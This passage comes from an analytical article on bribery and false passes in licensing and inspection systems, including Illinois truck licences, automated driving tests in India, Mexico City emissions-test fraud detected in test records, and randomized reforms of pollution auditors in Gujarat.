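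Retesting drivers years later can also miss false passes, because the drivers may have learned on the job. Someone who bought a licence in 1995 and drove a truck for the next four years had probably learned to drive it by 1999, and so could pass the second test. The retest of the Mega graduates was written, so it could not show whether they had been able to handle a truck at any time.

The re-test was also not fully independent, because the secretary of state's office was checking its own work. The office posted police at the testing sites, and in July 1999 it used a newly written test. Yet Ryan told the panel that prosecutors had charged nine more of the office's employees with taking bribes from undercover operatives in the summer and autumn of 1999, while the recalls were under way. Some of the drivers who passed the re-test may therefore have passed through bribery both times.

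The recalls therefore show only that many drivers whom Illinois had approved could not or would not pass when called back, including about half of the panel's larger group. The figures do not show how well the offices screened applicants, because nobody knows how many unqualified applicants the same examiners turned away.

### The crash of 1994

On 8 November 1994 a heavy metal part fell from a truck driven by Ricardo Guzman on a motorway near Milwaukee. It punctured the fuel tank of a van carrying Duane and Janet Willis and six of their nine children. The van caught fire, and all six children died. Guzman held an Illinois commercial driver's licence from the McCook office, and the crash became the best-known case in the licensing scandal.

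In September 1999 Gonzalo Mendoza, who worked for a Chicago trucking company, pleaded guilty and admitted arranging automatic passes in the written and road tests for more than 80 drivers, including Guzman. His plea is good evidence, and the strongest available, that Guzman's tests were fixed, but it does not show that Guzman paid or knew. Earlier that month, Heavy Duty Trucking's *Illinois CDL Scandal Tied To Fatal Crash* (1999) had reported that prosecutors had not accused Guzman of wrongdoing or said outright that bribes had paid for his licence. When lawyers in the Willises' civil suit asked Guzman whether he had paid a $1,200 bribe and received the test answers, he invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, which is not an admission.

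The evidence about who gave him the road test is weaker. A criminal complaint accused Marion Seibel, a former manager at McCook. She later admitted fixing scores for Mendoza's applicants between 1994 and 1996, but Wisconsin's attorney general dated Guzman's licence to November 1992.

It is unknown whether Guzman could have passed an honest test. In May 1999 a judge ordered him to take the written and driving tests within a day. He did not appear, and White cancelled his CDL.

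It is also unclear how much Guzman's competence contributed to the crash. The Willises claimed that other truckers had warned him by radio about the loose part and that he did not understand because they spoke English. Orr describes this allegation as unproven. But Wisconsin's attorney general told the FMCSA panel that Guzman had admitted in court testimony to ignoring warnings about the truck's condition because he feared a citation if he stopped. A driver who had earned his licence honestly could make the same choice. The firms sued by the Willises settled for $100 million, but the settlement did not establish which account is true.

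The panel attributed at least nine road deaths to drivers with illegally obtained Illinois CDLs. The count does not show how many of the nine would have lived if the examiners had been honest. The sheriff of Milwaukee County told the panel that over half of the Illinois truck drivers in 165 accidents had suspect licences. His definition of "suspect" included drivers whose criminal record nobody had checked, and he had no comparable figure for Illinois truckers who had not crashed.

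The crash could have prompted the recalls four years earlier. Russell Sonneveld, an investigator in the secretary of state's office, suspected payoffs at McCook and wanted to alert the Wisconsin police. He said his superior, Inspector General Dean Bauer, told him to leave it alone, according to court documents described by Heavy Duty Trucking. Federal prosecutors indicted Bauer in 2000, accusing him of hastily closing an investigation into the accident.

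### Pass rates when sensors replace the examiner

Delhi opened its first automated test tracks in March 2019. Cameras and sensors score the applicant on 24 points, and the licensing officer only supervises and signs the system's result sheet. According to the transport department, the failure rate across three licensing centres rose from 16.2% under human examiners to 48.9% on the automated tracks. At Burari, the newest of the three tracks, nearly 73% of applicants failed in the first eight days.

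The test changed at the same time, so the difference can't be treated as the share of applicants who used to buy their way through. The old test, still in use at seven other offices in 2019, required an applicant to drive straight along a main road for less than a kilometre. The new one included reversing round an S-shaped bend, driving uphill and steering through a figure of eight. A transport official attributed the extra failures to the harder test. Under the old test, even an honest examiner would have passed people who could not reverse, so the figures alone do not show that anybody paid.

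The pass rates do allow a rough check. If everyone who passed the old test could drive, at least 84% of Delhi applicants were competent. Only 51% pass the new test, so it would be failing at least 39% of competent drivers. The next table repeats this calculation for two other places, assuming that the same kinds of people applied before and after the change.

| Place | Passed before | Passed after | Competent drivers the new test must fail if the old one made no false passes |
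|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi, three centres, 2019 | 84% | 51% | At least 39% |
| Tirupati, all vehicles, 2025 | 80% | 46% | At least 43% |
| Mohali, cars, 2025 | About 90% | 40% | At least 56% |

If a new test fails fewer good drivers than the last column requires, the old one must have let bad drivers through. This assumes that applicants were equally good drivers under both systems, which may not hold. At two of the Delhi centres, 9,343 people took the test in the last four months of the old system and 6,215 in the first four months of the new one, a fall of a third. If mostly people who could not drive stayed away, the new applicants were better than the old, and the required failure rate among good drivers is even higher. Repeat attempts could lower it, because if the offices count every attempt, one person who fails three times adds three failures.

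Delhi's 39% failure rate is plausible for drivers who had never had to reverse round a bend in a test, so the city's pass rates alone are weak evidence of false passes. The 2004–2005 experiment there, in which many licence holders could not identify the pedals, is still better evidence.

In Andhra Pradesh, the southern state that includes Tirupati and Nellore, the new tests are so strict that we can learn almost nothing about the old ones from their results. Deccan Chronicle's *Automated driving tests raise safety standards; pass rate falls* reports that only 13% of car applicants passed in Tirupati during the first 20 days, compared with 64% of two-wheeler applicants. In Nellore, no car applicants passed at first. Sensors now recorded small errors that examiners used to overlook, and applicants failed on their third mistake. Officials had also stopped the practice runs that applicants could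 once buy for Rs 50, because they feared damage to the sensors. One man who failed said he had been driving for years.

Nellore's results improved a little with time. *High-Tech Driving Tests Leave Aspirants Stunned* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that 2,234 of 5,888 two-wheeler candidates passed between January 2025 and January 2026, or 38%, compared with 20–25% at the start. Some of the early failures may therefore have come from unfamiliarity with the track. Of 3,544 car candidates, 150 passed, which is 4.2%, although the newspaper prints 2.62%. If even half of these candidates could drive, the test passed fewer than one competent driver in ten. The local transport officer blames poor preparation, and he may be partly right, but we can't tell how many of the failures were deserved without some other measure of how well the candidates drive.

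Punjab's evidence is stronger because it doesn't rest on the new test alone. The Tribune's *Punjab* describes a pilot at the Mohali test range that used a smartphone-based scoring system and an iris scan to confirm identity. The pass rate for cars fell from nearly 90% to 40%. Scoring became more exact here too, and the Nellore results mean we can't rule out that the new test fails 56% of good drivers. But at Phillaur, another of the state's test centres, every applicant passed between September 2024 and February 2025. A test that nobody fails has a screening power of 1, and unless no bad drivers applied in those six months, the centre passed people who should have failed.

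Punjab's anti-corruption bureau had also found that licence brokers and transport officials were getting applicants through the state's automated driving test by filing old test videos under their names and sending substitutes to drive. The automated tracks, in use since 2016, recorded whether the driver wore a seat belt, obeyed the signals and parked properly, but not who the driver was. A competent driver may well have earned the pass on file, but someone else received the licence. The brokers also used the same vehicles repeatedly, which someone comparing different applicants' records could have noticed.

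## Mexico City emissions tests: detecting bought passes in the test records

Technicians at Mexico City's emissions-testing centres filed one car's test as another's, much as brokers in Punjab did with driving tests. Paulina Oliva (2012), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, found a way to detect this in the centres' own records. From tests in 2003, she estimated that at least 9.6% of the owners of older cars had bought a pass, for about $20. Most cars still underwent a real test, whereas most licence holders in Delhi had hired a broker and skipped the road test.

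### The test and the way round it

Mexico City introduced compulsory emissions tests in 1990. Every car has to pass one twice a year, and owners can choose any centre in their state. In 2003 the Federal District, the core of the city, had 80 licensed centres, all but three of them private. Owners pay the centres that test their cars, just as factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hire and pay the auditors who check their pollution. In 2003 a first attempt cost 175 pesos ($16), every second attempt was free, and owners could make as many attempts as they wanted.

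An employee enters the car's details from its registration card. A technician puts the car on rollers and connects a probe to the tailpipe, and a computer records the levels of four gases at 24 and at 40 km/h. The car must be within the limits at both speeds. Nobody can enter the emissions readings by hand, and the technician sees the result only when the computer prints the certificate.

A car that failed got no windscreen sticker, so the police could easily spot it. Fines ranged from 850 to 3,500 pesos ($79 to $325). Under a separate programme, most cars had to stay off the road one day a week. Cars of model year 1993 or later could avoid this by meeting a stricter emissions limit. Older cars were not eligible for the exemption, so a pass only allowed their owners to drive legally on the other days.

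The computer recorded emissions directly from the tailpipe, but a technician typed in the car's details. A bribed technician could therefore enter the details of a dirty car and test a clean one, known as an *auto madrina* or donor car. The donor was usually another customer's car that had just passed. In 2002 reporters from the newspaper *Reforma* took a car that exceeded the limits to seven randomly chosen centres, and six gave them a certificate for a "tip" of $5 to $40. The centres were already required to have surveillance cameras, and the environment ministry inspected them without warning.

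### Finding donor cars in the data

A centre that uses a donor car records the same car's emissions several times in a row under different names. The table shows a hypothetical run of tests in one lane.

| Time | Car on the record | Hydrocarbons (ppm) | Carbon monoxide (%) | Nitrogen oxides (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | 1986, 8 cylinders | 182 | 1.90 | 1,450 |
| 10:14 | 2001, 4 cylinders | 31 | 0.15 | 210 |
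| 10:18 | 1984, 8 cylinders | 33 | 0.15 | 204 |
| 10:22 | 1989, 6 cylinders | 30 | 0.16 | 215 |
| 10:35 | 1997, 4 cylinders | 74 | 0.50 | 620 |

Each of these records would look normal on its own, but the second, third and fourth together suggest that the technician tested the 2001 car three times and recorded two of the results for much older cars. Repeat readings from one car vary a little, but far less than readings from different cars.

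Two similar cars can of course arrive one after the other, so Oliva first allowed for what the records reveal about each car. For each centre she estimated an equation of this form:

reading = γ × previous reading in the same lane + effects of the car, time and lane + remainder.

The equation accounts for the car's characteristics, including its age, make, engine size and mileage. If every reading comes from the right car, the previous car's emissions should not help to predict the next car's, so γ should be zero. A positive γ suggests that some consecutive readings came from the same car. Oliva estimated the equation for all four gases and tested whether the four values of γ were jointly zero.

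Honest testing could still produce a pattern if, for example, a firm brought in several badly maintained vans together. Centres send cars that arrive together to several lanes, so Oliva also controlled for the readings in neighbouring lanes at about the same time. A machine that always reads too low wouldn't be mistaken for cheating either, because the equation allows for a constant difference between lanes.

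She found evidence of donor cars at 63 of the 80 centres, using a 5% significance level. If all the centres had been honest, about four would have shown such evidence by chance. A centre with many emissions tests on record can show it even if it cheats for only a small share of its customers, so the 79% of centres with evidence of cheating doesn't mean that 79% of passes were bought.

Oliva checked the finding in three other ways. She shuffled the order of tests within the same centre and part of the day, and found more near-identical consecutive readings in the true order than in the shuffled ones. The working paper's main text reports this result for 75 centres, and its appendix reports it for all 80. Readings were also more alike when tests followed each other within five minutes, as expected if the technician had left the same car connected. Finally, a car's model year predicted its recorded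 emissions less well at the centres with the strongest signs of donor cars. Air temperature, which affects whichever car is actually tested, did not lose predictive power in the same way.

The method misses some cheating. If a technician used his own car as the donor for a single customer, the record before the customer's would belong to an unrelated car, and no readings would repeat. The method would also miss a donor car that the technician moved to another lane or brought back later in the day, and an owner who tampered with his engine before the test. Tampering apparently became less common after the city began checking additional gases in 2002. The model-year comparison is somewhat reassuring. These other methods would also weaken the link between a car's age and its recorded emissions, but that link was strongest at the centres with the least evidence of donor cars.

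### From suspicious centres to a number of bribes

The detection method identifies cheating centres but not the car owners who paid for a pass. To estimate how many did, Oliva needed to know how often cars would pass if nobody cheated. She sorted the centres into ten groups by the strength of the evidence against them. She then used records from the group with the weakest evidence to estimate how a car's characteristics affect its chance of passing, and predicted pass rates at the other centres from that estimate. At centres with moderate or strong evidence of cheating, actual pass rates were up to six percentage points higher than predicted.

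Bribery leaves fewer failures in the test records than honest testing would produce. Suppose cars of a certain type have a 60% chance of passing an honest test. If every owner took one, about 40 in 100 cars would fail, so a count of only 32 implies that a fifth of the owners avoided it. In Oliva's model, they do this by bribing the technician, which guarantees a pass, or by postponing the test and risking a fine.

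In the model, an owner knows his car's chance of passing and picks the cheapest option, unless random circumstances such as a busy day change his choice. The next table uses Oliva's estimates of 193 pesos for the bribe and 0.61 for the weight owners give to the 850-peso fine. It also uses 120 pesos for the time spent on each visit, which is within her range of 106 to 151. P is the chance of passing honestly.

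| Option | Expected cost at the first test (pesos) | Expected cost after one failure (pesos) |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe | 175 + 120 + 193 = 488 | 120 + 193 = 313 |
| Honest test | 295 + (1−P) × cost of a second round | 120 + (1−P) × cost of a third round |
| Put it off | 0.61 × 850 = 519 | 519 |

With these numbers, and leaving out the random circumstances, an owner bribes at once only if his chance of passing is below about 38%. After one failure the threshold rises to about 56%, because failing the free retest would mean paying the fee again. For a car with a 75% chance of passing, roughly the average, the honest route costs about 347 pesos, much less than a bribe. The free retest helps Oliva estimate the size of the bribe and the value of time separately, because a cheap bribe and a high value of time both reduce failures at the first test but affect the second test differently.

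Oliva's main model leaves out repairs because she found little sign that owners repaired their cars in response to the test. About 80% of retests took place on the same day as the failure, which left little time for a garage visit. She used the higher pass rate among owners who came back on another day to calculate that at most 1.5 to 2% of those who retested had made repairs. An extension of the model lets owners get a tune-up before the first test. She assumes that a tune-up costs 400 pesos per half-year and raises the chance of passing to 90%, which would lower the expected cost of testing without a bribe to about 310 pesos. Since a bribe costs 488 pesos in total, even the owner of a car with almost no chance of passing would save only 178 pesos on testing by getting the 400-peso tune-up. Fuel savings make the tune-up worthwhile for some owners, but the model predicts that only 0.6% would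 choose it.

### Who bought passes, and how much screening survived

Oliva fitted the model to tests from the second half of 2003 for 17,659 cars, a 5% random sample of those too old to qualify for an exemption from the weekly driving ban. The estimates therefore don't cover newer cars, although the summary of the journal version refers only to "car owners".

| What the owner did | Estimated share |
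|---|---|
| Passed an honest test at the first attempt | 68.0% |
| Bribed at the first attempt | 6.7% |
| Failed, then passed an honest retest | 14.6% |
| Failed, then bribed | 2.9% |
| Failed two honest tests | 5.2% |
| Put the test off | 2.6% |

The second and fourth rows add up to the 9.6%, which leaves out anyone who bribed after failing twice. Among cars that passed within two attempts, about one in ten had a purchased approval.

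According to Oliva's model, the buyers were mainly owners whose cars were likely to fail. But she never observed a buyer, and the pattern follows largely from her assumption that owners know their chances of passing and compare costs. She also assumed that competition between centres led to a single price for everyone, so her study can't show whether technicians charged more for dirtier cars.

The free retests probably weakened the test's screening more than bribery did. More cars got through by failing and then passing an honest retest (14.6%) than by bribery (9.6%), and some of the cars passed through bribery would have passed anyway. Few of the cars that passed on a retest had been repaired, so many were presumably close to the limit and passed the second time by chance. In a study of Phoenix that Oliva cites, Wenzel and colleagues found that 8% of cars that passed at the first attempt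 would fail an immediate retest, compared with 32% of cars that had failed once and then passed.

Suppose a clean car passes 90% of the time and a dirty one 30%. One honest test then has a screening power, the ratio of the two pass rates, of 3. If everyone who fails may try once more, 51% of the dirty cars get through and the ratio falls to 1.9. The same share of dirty cars would get through if there were no retests but 30% of their owners bought a pass. With unlimited attempts the ratio approaches 1 even if every technician is honest, and the sticker shows mainly that the owner was willing to keep paying and queueing.

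### How firm the 9.6% is

The estimated share of owners who bribed depends heavily on the honest pass rate, meaning the pass rate among owners who didn't bribe. Oliva illustrates this with a simpler calculation. The pass rate was 78.6% overall and 75.9% at the low-cheating centres. If bribers always pass and everyone else passes 75.9% of the time, about 11% of owners bribed. That figure would be 15% if the honest pass rate were one point lower and 7% if it were one point higher. When she took the honest rate from the second and third groups of centres instead of the first, her own estimate rose from 9% to 14%.

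Oliva regards 9.6% as a lower bound because owners of dirty cars may seek out centres that take bribes. The cars left at the honest centres would then be unusually clean, making the honest pass rate look too high. The 14% estimate fits this explanation. However, Oliva also writes in the working paper that older cars with larger engines and higher mileage tended to go to the low-cheating centres, which would bias the estimate in the other direction unless that sentence is an error. The sample also excludes the roughly 1% of owners who changed centres after failing, some of whom may have been looking for a technician who took bribes.

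In the model, a car has the same chance of passing a retest as it had of passing the first test. In practice, a car that has just failed probably pollutes more than is typical for its age and make. This may be why the model fits worst for cars that failed once and then got a certificate, although the error is only 2.5 percentage points. A simpler version, in which everyone bribes after two failures, gives a similar cheating rate of 8% and a bribe of 231 pesos.

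### What ending the bribes would achieve

In Oliva's simulation, raising the bribe until nobody pays it leads only about 0.4% of owners to repair their cars. Most of the others risk the honest test and use the free retest. An owner could still postpone the test at an expected cost of 519 pesos, so a tune-up would save him at most about 209 pesos in testing costs.

A tougher package would have a larger effect. If every retest cost 175 pesos, the minimum fine rose to 1,800 pesos and enforcement pushed the bribe up to 700 pesos, about 4% of owners would repair their cars. Oliva estimates in the working paper that this would eliminate 1,443 tons of emissions, about as much as the city's traffic produces in half a day, and save about four lives a year. She values the health benefit at $1.5 million and the extra cost to owners at $3.7 million.

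About $2.2 million of that cost is fees that owners would pay to the centres, which is not a loss to society. The remaining cost roughly equals the benefit. But the paper's conclusion gives the $3.7 million as the cost of one six-month cycle, while the lives saved are annual. If the cost does recur every six months, the package still costs more than it gains. The journal version of *Environmental Regulations and Corruption* (Oliva 2015) keeps the 9.6% and the $20 but raises the emissions saved to 3,708 tons, again at a high cost to owners. The dollar figures above correspond to the earlier tonnage. In both versions, most of the gain depends on changing the retest fees and fines as well as stopping the bribes.

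### Cheating after 2003

The city later tightened its supervision. *La verificación vehicular en la Ciudad de México* (Ugalde, 2020) describes a remote monitoring centre, set up in 2013, where staff watched the testing centres through 1,924 cameras, and officials who posed as customers. Testing staff were still assigning one car's results to another in 2015, and a bribe typically cost 100 to 300 pesos in 2016. After a severe smog episode that March, the federal government announced new rules for July. *Mexico cracks down on capital's car pollution* (AFP, 2016) reported that inspectors would read emissions from the on-board computers of cars made after 2006, about two-thirds of those in the capital, while a central system would monitor tailpipe tests of the rest. The city's comptroller reported closing 37 testing centres in the first half of 2016. The old operating permits lapsed at the end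 of 2017, and a new testing system replaced the old one in 2018. Ugalde cites a press report from May 2017 that 200 pesos still guaranteed a pass in the neighbouring State of Mexico despite the new rules. He doesn't estimate the share of passes bought after the changes, and it can't be inferred from the number of closures, which depends partly on how hard inspectors looked.

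## Gujarat pollution audits: inspectors chosen and paid by the plants they judge

Mexico City's technicians took bribes, but in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, a factory could get a favourable pollution report for an ordinary, legal fee. State rules required each plant to hire and pay its own auditor, so the auditor's income depended on giving a pass. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with auditors whom the plants neither chose nor paid.

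### How the old audits worked

In 1995 farmers sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal (3ie, *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, 2019). The Gujarat High Court then ordered yearly audits of highly polluting plants, in addition to inspections by the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An audit team spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the Board. A plant that submitted no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

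The court had tried to limit the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The Board could also decertify an auditor who filed false reports.

Audit prices suggest that many auditors skipped at least some of the measurements. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as Rs 10,000 to 15,000 ($200 to $300), and plants that stayed under the old rules during the experiment paid about Rs 24,000 on average. An honest audit of a textile plant, with three visits and laboratory analysis, cost roughly Rs 40,000. The Board considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality, so false passes may have misled it less than their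 number suggests, but honest reports were also of little use to it.

### What the experiment changed

The sample was all 473 small and medium-sized plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, that had to use private audit firms. About nine in ten were textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left 240 under the old ones.

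Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept him. A central fund paid the auditor a flat Rs 45,000, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then re-tested a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the audit. The colleges had little reason to protect anyone because they were not allowed to audit plants of this class. Auditors knew from the start that there would be re-tests, but in the first year nobody announced a penalty for failing one.

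In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant, they scored the auditor's error as

(auditor's reading − re-test reading) / standard deviation of re-test readings.

The researchers scored an auditor's error on each pollutant by subtracting the re-test reading from his and dividing by the standard deviation of the re-tests. For example, the legal limit for biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen microbes use up in a wastewater sample, was 30 mg per litre. At plants whose wastewater received no further treatment elsewhere, re-tests averaged 191 mg, with a standard deviation of 203. An auditor who reported 28 mg at a plant where the re-test found 191 would score (28 − 191)/203, or −0.8. The researchers averaged these scores over the water pollutants and over the air pollutants, and then averaged the two results. They paid the most accurate half of auditors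 Rs 52,500 per audit, the next quarter Rs 40,000 and the least accurate quarter Rs 35,000, which kept the average at Rs 45,000.

Auditors filed 657 reports over the two years, with about 13,000 readings of eight pollutants. Five were measures of water pollution, including suspended solids and ammonia, and the other three were sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and particulates from boiler chimneys. Late in 2010, the colleges also re-tested some of the plants that were still under the old rules, whose auditors did not know this could happen. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings under each system with a second measurement at the same plant.

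### Readings just inside the limit

The limit for particulates was 150 mg per cubic metre of chimney gas. Under the old rules, auditors reported 73% of plants between 112.5 and 150 mg, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. In the re-tests, only 19% of plants fell in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the re-tests found 59% above it.

The number of readings implies that these percentages cover 74 plants. Auditors passed about 69 and failed five, but about 44 were over the limit when re-tested. Even if all five failed plants were over the limit, 39 of the 69 that passed (57%) were too. That is close to the 59% for all 74 plants, so the Board could learn almost nothing about a plant's particulates from a pass. The audits' screening power was between 0.83 and 1.13, depending on which plants the auditors failed.

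The auditors' readings clustered just inside the limit, but the re-tests did not. Both would have clustered there if plants had cut pollution only as far as the law required, or if the state had set the limit at a level that most plants already met. Auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the re-tests found. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to report narrow compliance by default than to measure and document a very clean chimney. If so, auditors invented readings for clean plants as well as dirty ones. The Board could have noticed the clustering in its own files, much as Oliva found repeated readings in Mexico City's test records.

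The next table gives results for all the pollutants, calculated from the paper's regression estimates. The last column shows the gap in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Rules and pollutants | Re-tests within the limit | Auditors' readings within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules, all | 56% | 85% | 29 |
| Old rules, water | 54% | 81% | 27 |
| Old rules, air | 59% | 90% | 31 |
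| New rules, all | 62% | 67% | 5 |
| New rules, water | 55% | 65% | 11 |
| New rules, air | 73% | 70% | −3 |

Under the old rules, at least 29% of all readings were false passes. The new rules cut the gap between audit and re-test pass rates by about 80%, to five percentage points. That figure averages water readings, which auditors still passed too often, and air readings, which they passed slightly too rarely. Auditors also still put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-tests.

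A re-test above the limit does not prove that the auditor lied about that plant, because pollution can change in ten days. But chance changes would push readings over the limit about as often as under it, so they cannot produce a gap of 29 points. Advance notice probably does not explain the gap either. Auditors booked their visits and the colleges did not, so a plant could have run its filters only on the day of the audit. But plants under the new rules had the same notice and more reason to prepare, and their gap was much smaller. A more serious limitation is that the re-tested plants under the old rules were not a random sample. The researchers gave priority to clients of auditors who were also working under the new rules, so the 29% figure may not hold for every audit firm in the two regions.

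### The same audit firms under both sets of rules

More audit firms volunteered for the new system than the researchers needed. If the volunteers were the more honest firms, reports would have improved without any firm changing its behaviour. But some firms worked under both sets of rules (nine of 42 in 2009 and 15 of 34 in 2010), so the researchers could compare a firm's reports on plants that had hired it with its reports on plants assigned to it.

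The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at an assigned plant than at its other clients. The difference across all firms was 15 points, so the improvement did not come from selecting better firms. It also probably did not come merely from auditors knowing they were being studied, or from extra income that let them afford better work, since either effect would have carried over to their other clients.

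These figures compare only audit reports, so they could partly reflect differences between the plants that chose a given firm and those assigned to it at random. A stricter comparison subtracts the re-test reading from each audit reading. Across all firms, the new rules raised reported pollution relative to the re-tests by 0.21 standard deviations, which removed about 70% of the average understatement. Within the same firm, the estimated increase is 0.15 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10, and is not statistically significant.

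### Which part of the package mattered

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, fixed pay and re-tests, because every plant under the new rules got all three. Duflo and colleagues considered the sample too small to test each part alone, and they argue that some parts would have failed without the others. An unchecked auditor can keep a higher fee and still invent readings or accept a side payment from the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in work despite occasional re-tests. Random assignment helps little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

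The size of the fee supports part of this argument. Auditors under the new rules earned about Rs 21,000 more per plant than the old average, but the researchers estimate that an auditor who had previously measured nothing would have spent about Rs 26,000 more on travel and sampling. On average, such an auditor would have made less by working honestly than he had before, so the raise alone gave him no reason to change. He would have needed to fear losing something, such as his certificate or future assignments.

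Duflo and colleagues report what they call tentative evidence that the re-tests had an effect of their own. When the colleges began re-testing plants under the old rules in late 2010, audit firms with a recently re-tested client in this group reported more accurately at their other plants under those rules. Their accuracy did not change at plants under the new rules, where they already expected re-tests. If this effect is real, unannounced re-tests can make auditors report more accurately even when they are chosen and paid by the plant.

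The evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect comes from its timing. Reports were already more honest in 2009, before the bonus existed, so they could improve without it. When the bonus began in 2010, reported pollution under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old rules, after allowing for the trend. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the bonus made auditors even more accurate.

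But other changes could have caused the jump. The researchers reallocated auditors at the start of 2010, and the number of firms working under the new rules rose from 18 to 27. Real pollution may also have been highest early in each year. Reported levels under the new rules fell through 2009, jumped, and fell again through 2010, roughly matching a seasonal cycle. The flat reports under the old rules do not rule out such a cycle, because auditors who invent their readings would not record one.

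The results are therefore good evidence that auditors report more honestly when the plant neither chooses nor pays them and someone checks their work, but not that changing who pays would be enough on its own.

### What the plants did

Between April and July 2011, about six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 of the plants, whether or not these had submitted reports. To isolate the effect of the audits, they left out plants that had also received extra government inspections in a separate experiment. Plants under the new audit rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution; the effect on air pollution was small and not statistically significant. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' research centre, J-PAL, describes the result as a 28% cut in emissions,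 but the article does not give that figure.

The share of readings within the limit rose by only three percentage points, from 57%, which is not a significant change. The dirtiest plants apparently cut their pollution but stayed above the limit. The Board's penalties gave them a reason to do this, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. When the Board's own inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

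The size of the reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few plants under the old rules with extremely high readings. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme values. They believe the high readings are genuine because other samples from the same plants were also far above average. They tentatively estimate benefits of about $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300, although the costs include only part of what plants spent on cutting pollution.

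### What Gujarat kept

The Board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the audit scheme, had to agree to any change. The new rules took effect in January 2015. According to J-PAL, plants now pay a fixed price and software assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the Board's staff can decide who audits a plant. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) reports that the Board still planned to allot auditors at random for 2020–21.

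The Board did not keep the re-tests. The approved plan had academic auditors rechecking the work, but 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, found that by 2019 Board officials were only reading through the reports themselves. A former official said that the Board had adopted the practicable suggestions and kept the rest for later. Gujarat thus adopted a weaker package than the experiment had tested. Plants can no longer choose a lenient auditor, but if a plant bribes its assigned auditor, a second measurement is now less likely to expose the auditor.

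Nobody appears to have counted false passes again since the reform. The closest check is CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter in the national government auditor's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat. It covers 26 audit reports on large plants from 2017 to 2019 and notes mismatches between the pollution auditors' air samples and data from the Board's inspections and continuous monitors. These mismatches cannot be treated as false passes because the chapter does not specify whether the pollution auditors' readings were too low. The audit reports were not public, so outsiders could not compare the figures either.

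The Board would struggle to re-test on a large scale with its present staff. CAG found that the number of operating consents the Board had granted under the main pollution laws more than tripled between 2008 and 2020, from 9,251 to 30,964, while the number of samples it analysed each year rose by only a quarter. In the experiment, the engineering colleges did the re-testing, so the Board needed no extra inspectors.

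Other states had not copied the reform by 2019. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on versions of it but still let plants certify their own compliance each year. According to Hindustan Times' *Env ministry amends guidelines for industries to cut repeated renewals, compliance burden*, India's environment ministry has since amended its guidelines to let private registered auditors visit plants and verify compliance, and environmentalists fear the change will leave industry unchecked. If plants can choose and pay these auditors, registration alone is unlikely to keep the reports accurate, because the auditors in Gujarat were certified too.

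## Health jobs sold for bribes: a case where quality did not fall

Weaver (2021), in *Jobs for Sale*, studied a health service in a developing country where officials sold supervisory posts for an average of 17 months' salary. The women who paid were about as good, on the traits he could observe, as those an honest procedure would have chosen.

### The posts and their price

The service relied on community health workers, all women, who brought expectant mothers to hospital, checked on newborns, advised pregnant women on nutrition and provided tuberculosis treatment. They earned a fee for each task. The government then added supervisors. Each came from the group of workers she would oversee, typically 15 to 25 women, and received a fixed monthly salary. Weaver's *Online Appendix for Jobs for Sale* covers 986 workers, 339 of whom applied to be supervisors. Its figures imply about 65 posts,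 or roughly five applicants per post.

The official rules awarded points for past performance as a health worker and included an interview, but in practice applicants offered money. The Center for Global Development, announcing a talk on an earlier version of the study, compared the process to a sealed-bid auction, in which bidders can't see one another's offers and only the winner pays. Applicants seemed to bid against one another. Their offers averaged nearly four months' salary more in large groups of workers than in small ones, and about four months more in the richest groups than in the poorest. Weaver argues that the number of rivals should not have affected the price if officials had picked the best candidate first and then charged her a fee.

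Officials also gave some weight to education and connections, though bribes mattered most. By his estimates, a political connection helped an applicant as much as an extra 4.7 months' salary in bribes, and each extra year of education helped as much as an extra 1.6 months' salary. Bribe size alone correctly predicts the winner in 82% of pairings between a successful applicant and a rejected rival, and adding education and connections raises this only to 88%.

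Surveyors collected these figures by interviewing the workers after officials had announced the appointments but before the supervisors started, and again six months into the job. They asked both appointees and unsuccessful applicants, so the study has 189 reported offers, 124 of them from women who did not get the post. For many of the appointees, Weaver relied on other workers' reports of what the appointee had paid. When he used only the groups in which the appointee had reported her own bribe, bribes still predicted who got the post, but education was no longer a statistically significant predictor. The evidence that officials favoured educated applicants is therefore weaker than the evidence that they favoured bribes.

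Many losing applicants reported no offer, and some refused to answer. If these applicants had secretly offered more than the winners, the jobs would not have gone to the highest bidders. This is unlikely, since they were poorer on average than the losers who did report a bribe offer.

### What makes a good supervisor

To judge the hires, Weaver needed a measure of quality that also applied to women who never got the job. He first measured results, using government records to track how the services each worker delivered changed over the 20 months after her supervisor started.

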